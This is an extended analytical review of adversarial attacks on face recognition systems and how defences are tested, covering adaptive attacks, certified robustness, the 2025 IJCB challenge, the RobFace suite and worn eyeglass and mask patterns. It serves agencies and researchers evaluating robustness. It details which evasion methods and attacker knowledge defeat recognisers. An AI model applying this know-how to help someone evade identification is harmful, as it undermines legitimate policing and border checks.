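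The developers' tests failed for fairly ordinary reasons. For the networks trained to differ, the attack stopped after 10 steps, while 250 larger steps were enough to reduce accuracy to 10%. For the blending defence, an attack adapted to the defence did little better than one that ignored the defence, which should have made the developers suspicious. For the set of detectors, the developers' attack wasted much of its budget trying to fool every detector at once when fooling one was enough. Tramèr and colleagues had at first expected this defence to survive because it looked so well tested.

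The error-correcting defence had an even clearer warning sign. Its developers reported almost 40% accuracy when the attacker could change every pixel value by half the full range. An attacker can use changes that large to turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so no classifier can do better than chance, which is 10% with ten categories. The developers nevertheless took their accuracy curve as evidence that the defence was sound.

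Tramèr and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of attacks cannot establish robustness, because for any given attack "it is possible to build a non-robust defense that prevents that attack". AutoAttack, the best automated test suite of the time, had been applied to four of the thirteen defences, and in two cases it only partly succeeded where a hand-designed attack broke the defence completely. Surviving a transfer attack is still weaker evidence, because even the best of these attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a defence with no real robustness can survive one. A forensic laboratory that runs a standard attack toolkit against a purchased recogniser should treat a good score as a minimum requirement.

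Tramèr and colleagues note that these results do not make the underlying ideas worthless. They also judge that the robustness of the set of detectors is unlikely to fall much further. Their figures are upper limits on robustness, which a better attack could still lower.

### Why adversarial training lost less

Detectors and input filters leave the recogniser vulnerable to perturbations that get past them. Adversarial training changes the recogniser itself, so there is no added component to get around.

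Adversarial training also gives developers some protection against overestimating their model's robustness, because they run a strong attack at every step and the model has to learn to handle any attack that works. Athalye and colleagues' attacks on the adversarially trained model succeeded on about half the images. This is a good sign for the reported score, because the attacks were working and the model resisted them on the rest.

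This argument depends on the attack used in training. The network units in the first row of the table blocked that attack, so the model trained on harmless images and ended up at 0.16%. Random pixel deletion had a milder version of the same problem, since adversarial training without it gives more than 40%. The blending defence kept 44%, but the underlying model already had 42.5% without it. These added components contributed almost nothing or did harm.

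*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) still counts adversarial training among the few defences that keep any advantage under adaptive attack, but describes its performance as poor. The 47% figure dates from 2018 and is a poor guide to what adversarial training now achieves on faces. The StyleAT results from September 2026 are a better guide, but they come from the developers' own tests, and outsiders have had only weeks to challenge them.

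### The "artificial immune system" for faces

An adaptive test can greatly change how robust a defence appears, as a recent face defence shows. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an input filter that rebuilds each photograph from standard face patterns computed from about 200,000 celebrity photographs. For each photograph, a neural network selects which of 1,500 patterns to use, typically around 500 by the end of training. The paper calls each selection an antibody. The rebuilt photograph loses anything the selected patterns cannot express, ideally including the perturbation. The adversarial training applies only to the filter, and the recogniser, ArcFace, stays unchanged.

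Ren and colleagues did test the filter adaptively. The figures are equal error rates on LFW under PGD, so lower is better.

| System | No attack | Ordinary attack | Attack adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace alone | 0.44% | 99.71% | 54.86% |
| ArcFace with the filter | 1.01% | 14.19% | 38.68% |

An equal error rate can exceed 50% here because the attack makes photographs of the same person score as less similar and photographs of strangers score as more similar, which reverses the normal order of the scores.

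Against the ordinary attack, the filter had a much lower equal error rate than the eight other defences compared, the best of which had a rate of 29.77%. The adapted attack nearly tripled the filter's rate, to 38.68%. At that rate, the system misses almost four in ten altered photographs that it should match and accepts almost four in ten altered photographs of strangers. A police search needs a far lower false match rate, which would raise the share of misses further.

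The adapted attack was probably not the strongest possible. It replaced the filter with a fixed stand-in that always uses all 1,500 patterns. A perturbation that survives a rebuild from all 1,500 can still vanish when the filter uses only 500. This contradicts Ren and colleagues' argument that a perturbation optimised against the full set should be hard for any selection to remove, because every selection is part of that set. The attack also left out the network that selects the patterns. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence wherever possible, and doing so here might raise the error rate further.

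The tests also cover evasion less thoroughly than impersonation. An attack that used only the system's decisions had to make a far larger change to evade recognition when the filter was present, but it took up to 10,000 steps and was not adapted to the filter. The test with simulated stickers covered only impersonation. Ren and colleagues explain that people who evade recognition physically usually prevent the system from detecting a face. This explanation leaves out people whose faces the detector finds but the recogniser fails to match, a case that matters a good deal for watch lists.

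One of their results counts against adversarial training. On a public set of photographs altered for transfer attacks, three defences based wholly or partly on it had equal error rates of 39% to 40%, no better than undefended ArcFace, while the filter had 20%. The comparison favours the filter somewhat, because nobody had designed those photographs to get past it.

AAAI, a large AI conference, reprinted Ren and colleagues' abstract in March 2026. The abstract repeats the claim that their defence surpasses earlier ones but omits the adaptive-attack result.

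### Certified robustness

A failed attack never rules out a better one. Some researchers have therefore looked for defences with a mathematical guarantee. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact guarantee. It works as follows:

1. The system makes many copies of the image and adds fresh random noise of strength σ to each.
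2. An ordinary classifier labels every copy, and the most frequent label becomes the answer.
3. From the label counts, the system computes a radius R. No perturbation smaller than R can change the answer.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the probability of the most frequent label, and p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The guarantee works because the noise is much larger than the perturbation, so the perturbation shifts the noisy copies only slightly and can change only a limited share of the votes. Because the system estimates the probabilities from a sample, the certificate has a small chance of error, which the operator can set as low as desired.

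Suppose σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. This budget limits the length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to pixel values between 0 and 1. A 112 by 112 colour photograph has 37,632 values, so a perturbation of length 0.64 spread evenly over them changes each by less than one brightness step. A change of 8 steps in every value, the budget in the RobFR training, has a length of about 6.1.

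Accuracy falls sharply as the certified radius grows. On ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues could certify correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The model tuned for the largest radius labelled only 44% of ordinary images correctly. These figures are from 2019, but part of the limit is mathematical. Cohen and colleagues proved that the vote shares alone cannot support a larger radius than their formula gives. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that the usual noise certifies only a ball, with the same limit in every direction, and describes efforts to certify other shapes.

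The certificate covers tiny changes anywhere in the image, but a worn object makes a large change in one area, which puts it far outside any such ball. If a scarf covers a tenth of the photograph and changes each pixel value there by 100 steps, the change has a length of about 24, eight times the largest radius in those tests. A scar on a fingertip is the same kind of change, because it replaces the ridges across a whole patch of skin.

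The certificate also applies to the neighbourhood of the image that the system receives, where it guarantees that the answer is stable but not that it is right. When the evader has altered the probe beforehand, a certificate can at best confirm that slightly different photographs of the same disguise would also fail to match. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) mentions a "Shadow Attack" that broke certified defences. Since no attack can contradict a correct proof, this one has to work outside the proof's conditions. The same is true of Kim and colleagues' synthetic faces, most of which got past the certified face model in the previous section.

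### Repeated attempts

An attack success rate usually describes one attempt. If attempts succeed independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 14%, roughly the share of altered photographs that Ren and colleagues' system missed under the ordinary attack, the chance over ten attempts is 1 − 0.86¹⁰, or about 78%. A defence that stops 86% of attempts gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

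Attempts are rarely independent, however. Most recognisers always give the same photograph the same score, so resubmitting it achieves nothing. New photographs of the same person, with the same disguise and camera, tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the method always works for 14% of people and never for the rest, so ten attempts still succeed for only 14% of people. If it works 28% of the time for half the people and never for the other half, the average success rate is again 14%, but ten attempts succeed at least once for 48% of people.

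Randomised defences are an exception. Tramèr and colleagues found that one of the thirteen defences they tested, which made new random choices on each run, mislabelled an unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. Submitting the same image ten times would give a 40% to 65% chance of at least one error. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than this calculation suggests, because the chance of success rises from one attempt to the next.

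The formula suits an impostor who can keep trying to unlock a phone. A fugitive may get only one attempt, because he risks arrest at the first match. If he passes several cameras, he has to evade all of them. With a 90% chance of evading each independent check, he has a 35% chance of getting past ten (0.9¹⁰). But if all ten cameras feed the same recogniser and he wears the same disguise, the checks are not independent, and his chance may be close to 90%. A second recogniser of a different design would then help the agency more than additional cameras.

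A passport applicant who uploads a photograph falls somewhere between the two. The office may reject the file and ask for another, but the applicant learns only that the file was unacceptable, not whether a later search would match it.

### Whether to publish a defence

An agency that keeps its defence secret makes evasion measurably harder, at least for a while. Kilany and Mahfouz include the defence among the things a black-box attacker does not know. In the results above, both StyleAT and the filter from Ren and colleagues held up far better when the attack did not take the defence into account. Guessing wrong about the defence can also weaken an attack, as the attack adapted to the filter was much weaker against ArcFace without the filter.

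The case for openness is that weak defences otherwise stay in use. Tramèr and colleagues could examine the thirteen defences because the developers published the code or supplied it on request, and some of the decisive errors were visible only in the code. If the developers had kept it secret, a police force could have bought a detector with a claimed detection rate of 71% when the real rate was zero. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that publishing attacks could help criminals, but judged that the benefit of better testing would outweigh this risk. They informed the developers first and knew of no working system that relied on any of the thirteen defences. Their judgement is easier to accept for research prototypes than for a system already in use at a border, which may take years to replace.

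Athalye and colleagues propose that a credible test should assume the attacker knows the model's design and how the developer trained it, and can submit images to it. The weights and the random choices made during a run may stay secret. This gives the attacker more knowledge and access than a fugitive actually has, but it is a sensible basis for a test because the agency alone cannot keep the design and training secret. The vendor may sell the same product to other customers, and employees change jobs.

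An agency can publish the design and test results, keep the weights and thresholds confidential, and give outside testers access to everything. It should use the score from the full-access test to decide how far to rely on the system. If the weights or thresholds leak, the agency may never find out, because successful evasion goes unnoticed.

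## A blind test with held-back attacks: the 2025 face recognition challenge

An adaptive test takes expert work on each defence, and its results are hard to compare across systems. A blind test takes less work. The organiser prepares one set of altered photographs, keeps it secret so that developers cannot tune their systems to it, and runs every system on it. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) describe a blind test held as part of the International Joint Conference on Biometrics (IJCB) in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*. They note that NIST's face recognition tests, covered in a later section, do not explicitly address computed perturbations.

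Youverse, a Portuguese authentication company, organised the challenge with a robotics institute at the University of Coimbra. According to Biometric Update's *IJCB’s facial recognition adversarial attack challenge kicks off* (2025), it opened in March 2025 with prizes of up to $3,500, and the organisers invited the leading teams to help write up the results. The organisers received ten requests for the data. The paper covers five teams, and its authors include members of three of them.

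### What the teams knew in advance

The organisers gave the teams photographs from two public collections, CelebA and LFW, along with altered versions made by ten attack methods and the software to make more. A team could enter a detector, which decides whether a photograph is altered, or a recogniser meant to keep working on altered photographs. The organisers then ran the entries on a private set of good-quality photographs, similar to those in visa applications. It contained:

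- 11,000 unaltered pairs showing the same person and 100,000 pairs showing different people
- 44,000 evasion attacks, made with four methods
- 220,000 impersonation attacks, made with two of those four methods

SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, the two methods used for both aims, follow the gradient of a substitute model to compute a faint perturbation. The substitute was an open-source version of ArcFace, which was not used in the evaluation, so these are transfer attacks. The other two methods are crude corruptions that need no model. One lays a grid of black lines over the face, and the other corrupts pixel values, leaving visible artefacts.

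Tremoço and colleagues describe the private attacks as unseen, but only the two crude corruptions were really unexpected. PI-FGSM is among the ten methods in the training data. SI-FGSM was new to the teams, but it is closely related to several of the ten, and the organisers used the same substitute model for the training and test images.

### How the recognisers did

The ranking uses a robustness score, (1 − EER) × (1 − attack success rate). The winner, Team-Roma, had an EER of 25.9% and an attack success rate of 30.8% over all attacks, which gives 0.741 × 0.692 = 0.51. A recogniser that guessed at random would have 50% for both and score 0.25, so only a score well above 0.25 is evidence of robustness.

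The table leaves out Gradient Ascent's second entry, which performed almost the same as its first. All figures except the EER and the overall score are attack success rates.

| | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Blurring the photograph | Restoring it with a neural network | Adversarial training |
| EER on unaltered pairs | 4.1% | 12.9% | 39.2% |
| Evasion, SI-FGSM | 14% | 21% | 41% |
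| Evasion, PI-FGSM | 41% | 28% | 41% |
| Evasion, grid of lines | 71% | 73% | 54% |
| Evasion, corrupted pixel values | 82% | 99.95% | 95% |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6% | 11% | 47% |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 20% | 14% | 47% |
| Robustness score, all attacks | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

The defences helped least against the attacks that differed most from the training data. The success rates averaged over the four evasion methods were 52%, 55% and 58%, so the entries were much closer on evasion than in their overall scores. An agency worried mainly about evasion would prefer the winner for its accuracy on ordinary photographs and would gain little from its defence.

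Under pixel corruption, 82% of evasion attempts against the winner succeeded, yet its EER was 23%. The gap suggests that the organisers counted successes at a fixed threshold, although the paper does not state this, whereas an EER is calculated at a threshold chosen separately for each attack. Most corrupted photographs still matched their owners better than strangers' photographs did, and a lower threshold would have correctly matched many of them. But an agency does not know which probes are corrupted and cannot lower the threshold for those alone, so the attack success rate is the better guide to a police search.

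Tremoço and colleagues call the blur "remarkably effective" against SI-FGSM impersonation. Blurring smooths away fine pixel changes, so it plausibly helps somewhat, but they report no results for the same recogniser without the blur. Team-Roma also started with a much better recogniser, which it had pretrained on CASIA-WebFace, a large face collection, although Tremoço and colleagues write elsewhere that all teams trained only on the data provided.

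A fairer comparison is how far each attack raised an entry's EER above its own starting point. In evasion, PI-FGSM raised it by 7.6 percentage points for Team-Roma and 3.8 for Gradient Ascent, and SI-FGSM raised it by 2.4 and 2.1. By this measure, Gradient Ascent's restoration network protected its recogniser at least as well as Team-Roma's blur did, and Team-Roma won because its recogniser was more accurate.

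All of the entries were probably weaker than the systems police forces buy. The winner's EER of 4.1% on unaltered photographs is about nine times the 0.44% that Ren and colleagues measured for undefended ArcFace on LFW, although the photographs differ. Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) reported that crude attacks consistently defeated biometric systems, which is true of the four competition entries, but the challenge did not test any police or border system. A clerk who looked at an uploaded photograph would notice a grid of black lines, so these attacks are a problem mainly where nobody inspects the image before the search.

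### Evasion against impersonation

SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM allow a direct comparison of evasion and impersonation. Against Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent, evasion succeeded about twice as often. Tremoço and colleagues write that the same pattern held for all teams and conclude that disrupting a match is generally easier than imitating a particular person. However, the pattern did not hold for SaeidUCC, where impersonation succeeded in 47% of attempts and evasion in 41%.

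In the RobFR tests, where the attacker had full access, impersonation was easier than evasion against nearly every ordinary model, so neither result shows which is easier in general. A large gallery requires a very high threshold, which probably makes evasion the easier of the two.

### The adversarially trained entry

SaeidUCC entered the only adversarially trained recogniser, which used PGD training, and came last. Tremoço and colleagues infer that the success of adversarial training depends heavily on how developers implement it and on whether the training attacks resemble those in the test. This entry is weak evidence for that inference, though it may be true, because the recogniser's EER on unaltered photographs was already 39%, when guessing gives 50%. Poor training is a likelier cause than the usual loss of accuracy from adversarial training, which is too small to explain this figure.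 The hardened RobFR models made errors on 9% to 15% of LFW pairs.

The entry was very stable under the gradient attacks, with its EER rising by only about half a percentage point when the organisers used them for evasion. Adversarial training is meant to produce this stability, but a recogniser that made little use of the face would be just as stable. The entry also had the best robustness score against the grid of lines, but that score was 0.26, barely better than guessing. A useful test of the method would compare the same network trained on the same photographs with and without adversarial training, and the challenge included no such pair.

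### Detectors and the base rate

The detection track looks far more successful. BioLab, a team from two Italian universities, won with a small network built to detect fine-grained traces of tampering. The team trained it to recognise each of the ten known attack methods separately, then added up the ten scores. It missed 0.19% of altered photographs (its APCER) and flagged 3.47% of genuine ones (its BPCER).

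These rates look very different when evaders are rare. Suppose an agency runs a million searches, and 100 of the probes come from people trying to evade recognition. The detector flags 100 × 0.9981, or practically all of them. It also flags 999,900 × 0.0347, or about 34,700 genuine probes. Only one alarm in about 350 is correct. In general, if p is the share of probes that are altered, the share of alarms that are correct is

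p × (1 − APCER) / [p × (1 − APCER) + (1 − p) × BPCER]

The table applies this calculation to the four detectors that raised any alarms.

| Detector | APCER | BPCER | Evaders flagged, of 100 | False alarms | Alarms per evader found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab, winning entry | 0.19% | 3.47% | 100 | 34,700 | 350 |
| BioLab, other entry | 0.16% | 16.98% | 100 | 169,800 | 1,700 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 100 | 152,100 | 1,530 |
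| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 91 | 4,300 | 48 |

If an examiner spends one minute on each alarm, reviewing the winning detector's alarms takes 580 hours and reviewing Team-Roma's takes 73. Although Team-Roma came third, most agencies would accept missing nine more evaders to save about 500 hours of work.

The ranking does not show this because altered photographs were common in the test. One of its four measures was the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. Given BioLab's error rates, its F1 score of 0.967 implies that about one test photograph in three was altered and about 94% of its alarms were correct. With 100 evaders in a million searches, the same detector's F1 score would be 0.006. For half of its alarms to be correct, at least one probe in 30 would have to be altered.

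The ranking also added up each entry's places on the four measures, which produced odd results. SaeidUCC's detector took first place for BPCER because it never raised an alarm, even though this meant it caught no attacks. The four detectors in the table ran at thresholds their teams had chosen, so the differences between their results partly reflect those choices. Comparing BPCER at a fixed APCER, as Busch recommends, would have been fairer.

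A single APCER for all attacks also hides that nearly all the detectors' difficulty came from one of them, the grid of lines. Team-Roma's detector had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.99 overall but 0.77 on the grid, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen grid image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one 77% of the time. If each of the four methods supplied a quarter of the altered photographs, missing 35% of the grid images and no other altered images would produce its APCER of 8.73%.

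The false alarm rates may be higher in practice, because the test photographs were of good quality and a detector that looks for fine-grained traces could easily mistake the compression and noise in a security camera frame for tampering. An agency can reduce false alarms by running the detector only when a search finds nobody above the threshold. If a tenth of searches end that way, false alarms fall from 34,700 to about 3,470. The agency would still check every evader whose search found no match, but not those whose probe matched a stranger. The reduction would be smaller if poor photographs tend both to fail in the search and to set off the detector.

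### What a stored set of attacks can miss

The organisers did not adapt any attack to any entry. An evader who knew about the blur could look for a perturbation that survives it, and one of the attacks that Croft and colleagues tested already allows for blurring. An attack adapted to the detectors would try to avoid setting them off as well as avoid a match. The challenge scores are therefore upper limits on how well the entries resist an informed evader.

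The gap can be large even when the attacker has no defence to adapt to. In *StyleAT*, visible edits computed on one undefended recogniser and used on another reached 43% to 86% of their white-box success rate, depending on the attack and the dataset.

Stored attacks can also understate the danger because of preprocessing, since an attack may fail when the system uses a different face detector. Croft and colleagues found that this effect is not symmetrical. With one attack and one pair of detectors, photographs altered for the first detector evaded a system using the second in 66% of cases, but the reverse succeeded in 94%. The resizing method made almost no difference. These figures are for a loose threshold, with a false match rate of 5%, and a stricter one would have made evasion easier.

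A recogniser can therefore score well on a stored set because its software crops faces differently from the software used to make the set. The score may change when the vendor replaces the face detector, even if the recogniser stays the same. Tremoço and colleagues do not report how each entry cropped its faces, so nobody can tell how much cropping affected the ranking. Test designers can reduce the problem by allowing for varied preprocessing when they make the images. When Croft and colleagues did so, the success rate in the 66% case rose to 90%.

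A complete system can also be harder to attack than its recogniser alone. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) notes that anti-spoofing models, which check for a live face in front of the camera, detect many perturbed images that a recogniser would accept. That may help at a border gate, but police searches of security footage often have no such check.

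### A test suite that agencies can reuse

A competition happens once, while vendors update their products repeatedly. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, describe RobFace, a stored set of altered photographs that a tester can run on any recogniser without access to its internals. It covers eight kinds of alteration, among them glasses, masks, age, pose, lighting and faint perturbations. They built it as follows:

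1. They took 6,000 pairs of photographs from public datasets.
2. For each kind of alteration, they used one recogniser to produce a range of altered versions, from harmless to very damaging. For glasses this gave about 600,000 test cases.
3. They attacked five recognisers with full access to measure how robust each one was.
4. A search program selected a small set of cases on which the five recognisers' scores followed those white-box results as closely as possible. For glasses it kept 2,334.

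Zhang and Sun then compared the suite with white-box attacks on nine recognisers, including the five used to build it. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for masks, age, pose and lighting. Depending on the recogniser, testing one kind of alteration took an average of 14 seconds to 3 minutes with the suite and 19 minutes to nearly 4 hours with the white-box attack.

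This is a useful saving, but nine recognisers is a small sample, and only those not used to build the suite provide an independent check. The results are also sensitive to how the test cases are selected. When Zhang and Sun removed the terms that favour strong and varied test cases, the glasses set matched the five recognisers perfectly but ranked the others almost in reverse order, with a correlation of −0.83. The scores can also be inaccurate even when the correlation is high. For lighting, the suite ranked the recognisers correctly, but its scores differed visibly from the white-box results.

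The nine recognisers were all standard models without special defences, so the suite provides limited evidence about hardened ones. An input filter that removes the stored perturbations would raise the score even if an adaptive attack could easily bypass it. The suite is more useful for checking whether a vendor's update has made a recogniser worse than for deciding whether a defence works.

A recogniser's results on one kind of alteration are also a poor predictor of its results on another. One recogniser was among the most robust to changes of pose and the least robust to glasses.

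Zhang and Sun also tested what happens when a developer trains on the published suite. After they fine-tuned the same recogniser on it, its score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98, but fell to 0.52 on a new selection of test cases drawn with a different random seed. They attribute the remaining gain to real improvement, because the fine-tuning acted as adversarial training. Some of it may instead be memorisation, because the new selection came from the same pool, which held about 100 versions of each pair, so the recogniser had probably trained on near copies of many of the test images.

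A secret random seed therefore only partly protects against a vendor who trains on the suite. An agency that wants to compare products over several years needs photographs of people who are not in any public dataset, and at least one kind of alteration that the vendors have not seen. The IJCB challenge can no longer provide unseen alterations, because Youverse released its benchmark, dataset and attack software when the competition ended, and developers can now train on them.

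## Worn patterns and training on covered faces

The 2025 challenge and the RobFace suite both consist of altered image files. A person walking past a street camera has no access to the image file, so they can only change what the camera captures, for instance by wearing a patterned object.

### The eyeglass experiments

*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) showed that worn patterns can be used to evade face recognition. The four researchers had full access to a recognition model and used it to compute patterns for eyeglass frames. Three of them then wore printed versions in front of a camera.

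They attacked three versions of a deep network that was among the most accurate of its time. One recognised 2,622 celebrities, and they used it only for tests on image files. The other two, which they used for the camera tests, recognised 10 and 143 people, including the three wearers. All three were closed-set models, which assign every photograph to someone in their training data. An evasion attempt succeeded if the model ranked somebody else first.

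Every wearer evaded recognition by the 143-person model in every photograph. Against the ten-person model, the wearers' success rates were 100%, 97% and 80%. The wearer with the 80% rate had failed completely on his first attempt, possibly because he was the only person in that model's training data who wore glasses. He reached 80% with larger, more noticeable frames. Impersonation was less reliable, with success rates from 16% to 100% depending on who imitated whom.

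Three people are too few to show how often the method works. If it worked for only 40% of people, all three would still succeed about 6% of the time. They also stood at a fixed distance, with neutral expressions, in a room without outside windows. The comparison photographs showed them without glasses, so the results do not separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of wearing any garish frames. In a side test on image files, even glasses without a computed pattern made a commercial service misidentify several images.

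Ranking somebody else first is also a weak test of evasion. The model still assigned an average probability of 0.35 to the wearer who reached 80%, so he would often have appeared near the top of a candidate list.

### A strong change in a small area

A worn object cannot use the faint changes that most adversarial training guards against. When Sharif and colleagues printed a perturbation and scanned it, pixels were off by an average of 22.9 brightness steps. The perturbations that fooled their models when spread over the whole face averaged only 1.7 steps, so printing errors would obscure them. A worn pattern therefore has to make large changes within the outline of the object.

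The linear example from the section on adversarial training shows why hardening against faint changes gives little protection against worn patterns. The ordinary model had 37,632 weights of 0.001 and gave a matching pair a score of 0.75. Frames covering 6% of the image contain about 2,258 pixel values. If these start at mid-grey, a pattern can move each by 0.5, to black or white, and lower the score by 2,258 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 1.13. This is enough for a miss and almost as much as the 1.18 from changing every value in the image by 8 steps.

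The hardened model relied on 200 pixel values with weights of 0.02, and the faint change could lower its score of 0.80 by only 0.13. If half of those 200 values lie around the eyes, under the frames, the pattern can lower the score by 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1.00, so the hardened model misses the pair too. Its training penalised the sum of the weights, which does not depend on how close together the important pixels are.

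Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik found the same weakness experimentally in 2020. PGD training and randomised smoothing had very limited effect against three well-known physical attacks, including the eyeglass frames.

### Training with filled rectangles

Their own defence, DOA (defence against occlusion attacks), trains the model on photographs in which a rectangle with a harmful pattern covers part of the image. If x is the photograph, p the pattern, and M a mask that is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere, the training image is

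x′ = (1 − M) × x + M × p

One training step works as follows:

1. The program compares possible positions for the rectangle and picks one where covering the face is likely to do the most damage. A cheap way to compare them is to lay a plain grey rectangle over each position and record the loss.
2. It keeps the rectangle there and fills it using repeated gradient steps, as in PGD. Pixel values inside the rectangle can change without limit, and those outside stay the same.
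3. It updates the model on the covered photograph, as in PGD training.

This is the min-max problem from before, except that the attacker now chooses a position and a filling. Filling a rectangle in nine steps at each of 100 positions would take 900 gradient computations per photograph. Choosing the position first, using a grey rectangle, cuts this to 100 simple evaluations and nine gradient computations. But the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst for a computed pattern, so the model may never train on the strongest attacks.

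A model does well in this training only if no single rectangle covers too much of the evidence it uses. In the linear example, suppose the 200 important pixel values are spread evenly over the image. Frames that cover 6% of the image then cover only 12 of these values and can lower the score from 0.80 to 0.68. A mask that covers 40% of the image covers 80 of them and can lower the score to zero, which is no longer a match.

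### What FACESEC found

Two of the three developers later helped re-test the defence in *FACESEC* (Tong and colleagues, 2021), which covered five publicly available recognisers: VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace. The tests varied the kind of change, the attacker's knowledge, the goal (evasion or impersonation) and whether the attacker computed a pattern for one photograph or a single pattern for many. The changes were faint perturbations, eyeglass frames, stickers, and a patterned mask over the nose and mouth. The objects were simulated in image files, and nobody wore them. The closed-set tests used 100 people with one test photograph each, so one percentage point is one photograph.

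The defence largely held on VGGFace, the network on which Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik had demonstrated it. The undefended model recognised 1% of faces with attacking frames and 2% of those with stickers, while the defended model recognised more than 70% of both. Tong and colleagues put the original gain against frames at 80%, presumably in percentage points.

Mask attacks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five retrained networks, including VGGFace. On the fifth, FaceNet, the defence cut the success rate of mask attacks from 100% to 24%, but it helped much less against frames and stickers. An agency therefore cannot assume that a result for one object or network applies to another.

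*FACESEC* also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the training photographs or the architecture, which is the design of the network. These are evasion success rates against the closed-set models without the defence, averaged over the five networks:

| Change | Knows neither | Training photographs only | Architecture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint perturbation | 76% | 79% | 91% | 98% |
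| Eyeglass frames | 11% | 13% | 55% | 99% |
| Stickers | 2% | 3% | 40% | 97% |
| Patterned mask | 28% | 36% | 68% | 100% |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing a network's architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing its training data. This was true of all five networks for the three worn objects. Stickers succeeded against FaceNet 92% of the time when the attacker knew the architecture and 1% when the attacker knew the training photographs.

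However, the experiment may exaggerate the difference. Tong and colleagues built each closed-set model by adding a final layer to a published, pretrained network and training it further. Their description suggests that they built the attacker's substitute the same way. If so, a substitute with the right architecture also started from the same pretrained weights as the target. An agency should therefore ask its vendor whether a product builds on a public model, because an attacker could download that model too.

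When the attacker knew neither, mask attacks succeeded at almost the same rate on every network, between 26% and 30%. Part of their effect may come from hiding the lower face, whatever the pattern. The grid of black lines in the 2025 challenge also caused many misses without a computed pattern. A test that includes a plain mask of the same size would show how much the pattern adds.

Police searches are open-set, meaning that the gallery holds people who are not in the training data. In open-set tests with the threshold at a false match rate of 0.1%, frames made by an attacker who knew neither the data nor the architecture succeeded against VGGFace in 79% of attempts and against FaceNet in 54%, compared with 23% and 13% in closed-set tests. Some of the increase is probably due to the threshold, because a closed-set model finds the right person as long as he outscores the other 99, even if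 his score is poor. The re-test of rectangle training covered only closed-set models, so it is weak evidence that the defence would help in a police search.

An evader might buy a ready-made object instead of having one computed for his own face, so it matters how widely a single pattern works. When an attacker with full knowledge had to use the same pattern on 20 photographs, the average success rate fell to 20% for frames but only to 71% for masks. But an agency that obtains one copy of a shared pattern can train a detector to recognise it.

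### From simulation to camera

Tong and colleagues argue that simulated attacks give a lower limit on a system's robustness to real ones, because a simulated attacker can set every pixel exactly. This is true only if the simulation finds the strongest pattern, and developers' attacks on their own defences often miss it. A recogniser that fails in simulation may still recognise somebody wearing the printed object.

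A printed pattern looks different to the camera when the wearer turns his head or the light changes, and distance removes detail. If the system enlarges a face from 30 pixels wide to 112, anything narrower than about four pixels in the enlarged image was less than one pixel wide in the footage. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) calls digital attacks "notoriously difficult to transfer to the physical world". Attack researchers compensate by computing patterns that work across many simulated sizes, rotations and lighting conditions. Testers have to do the same, or a recogniser may seem robust only because the test pattern was fragile.

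Video makes evasion harder still. An evasion success rate of 80% means that the model still recognised the wearer in about one in five photographs. A system that searches every frame of a video needs only one frame to match, although searching more frames also produces more false matches.

The same conditions make physical tests laborious. With five angles, four kinds of lighting, four distances and 50 wearers, a tester needs 4,000 photographs of one object and another 4,000 of the same people in ordinary glasses for comparison. An adaptive test also needs a new pattern and new photographs whenever the vendor updates the recogniser.

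Realistic tests are rare. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 40 papers published since 2016. It cites 26 works for laboratory tests, in which researchers control the lighting and distance, and four for tests of complete systems in uncontrolled conditions. Its examples of complete systems are phones and commercial apps, where impersonation is the main concern.

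More recent work suggests that an agency cannot rely on patterns that work in simulation to fail in front of a camera. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports that a worn pattern evaded a current recogniser and also deceived a second model that the researchers had not used to compute the pattern.

The broadest recent physical test of defences involved software that detects people in images, not face recognition. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) tested nine defences against one patterned outfit. In front of a real camera, the outfit evaded the undefended detector 96% of the time and each of the nine defended ones more than 64% of the time. The researchers computed the pattern using only three of the defended detectors, but it also worked against the other six. The defences worked better when the wearer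 stood side-on to the camera, and their performance also varied with distance, so a test from one position could have ranked them misleadingly.

### Finding and covering the pattern

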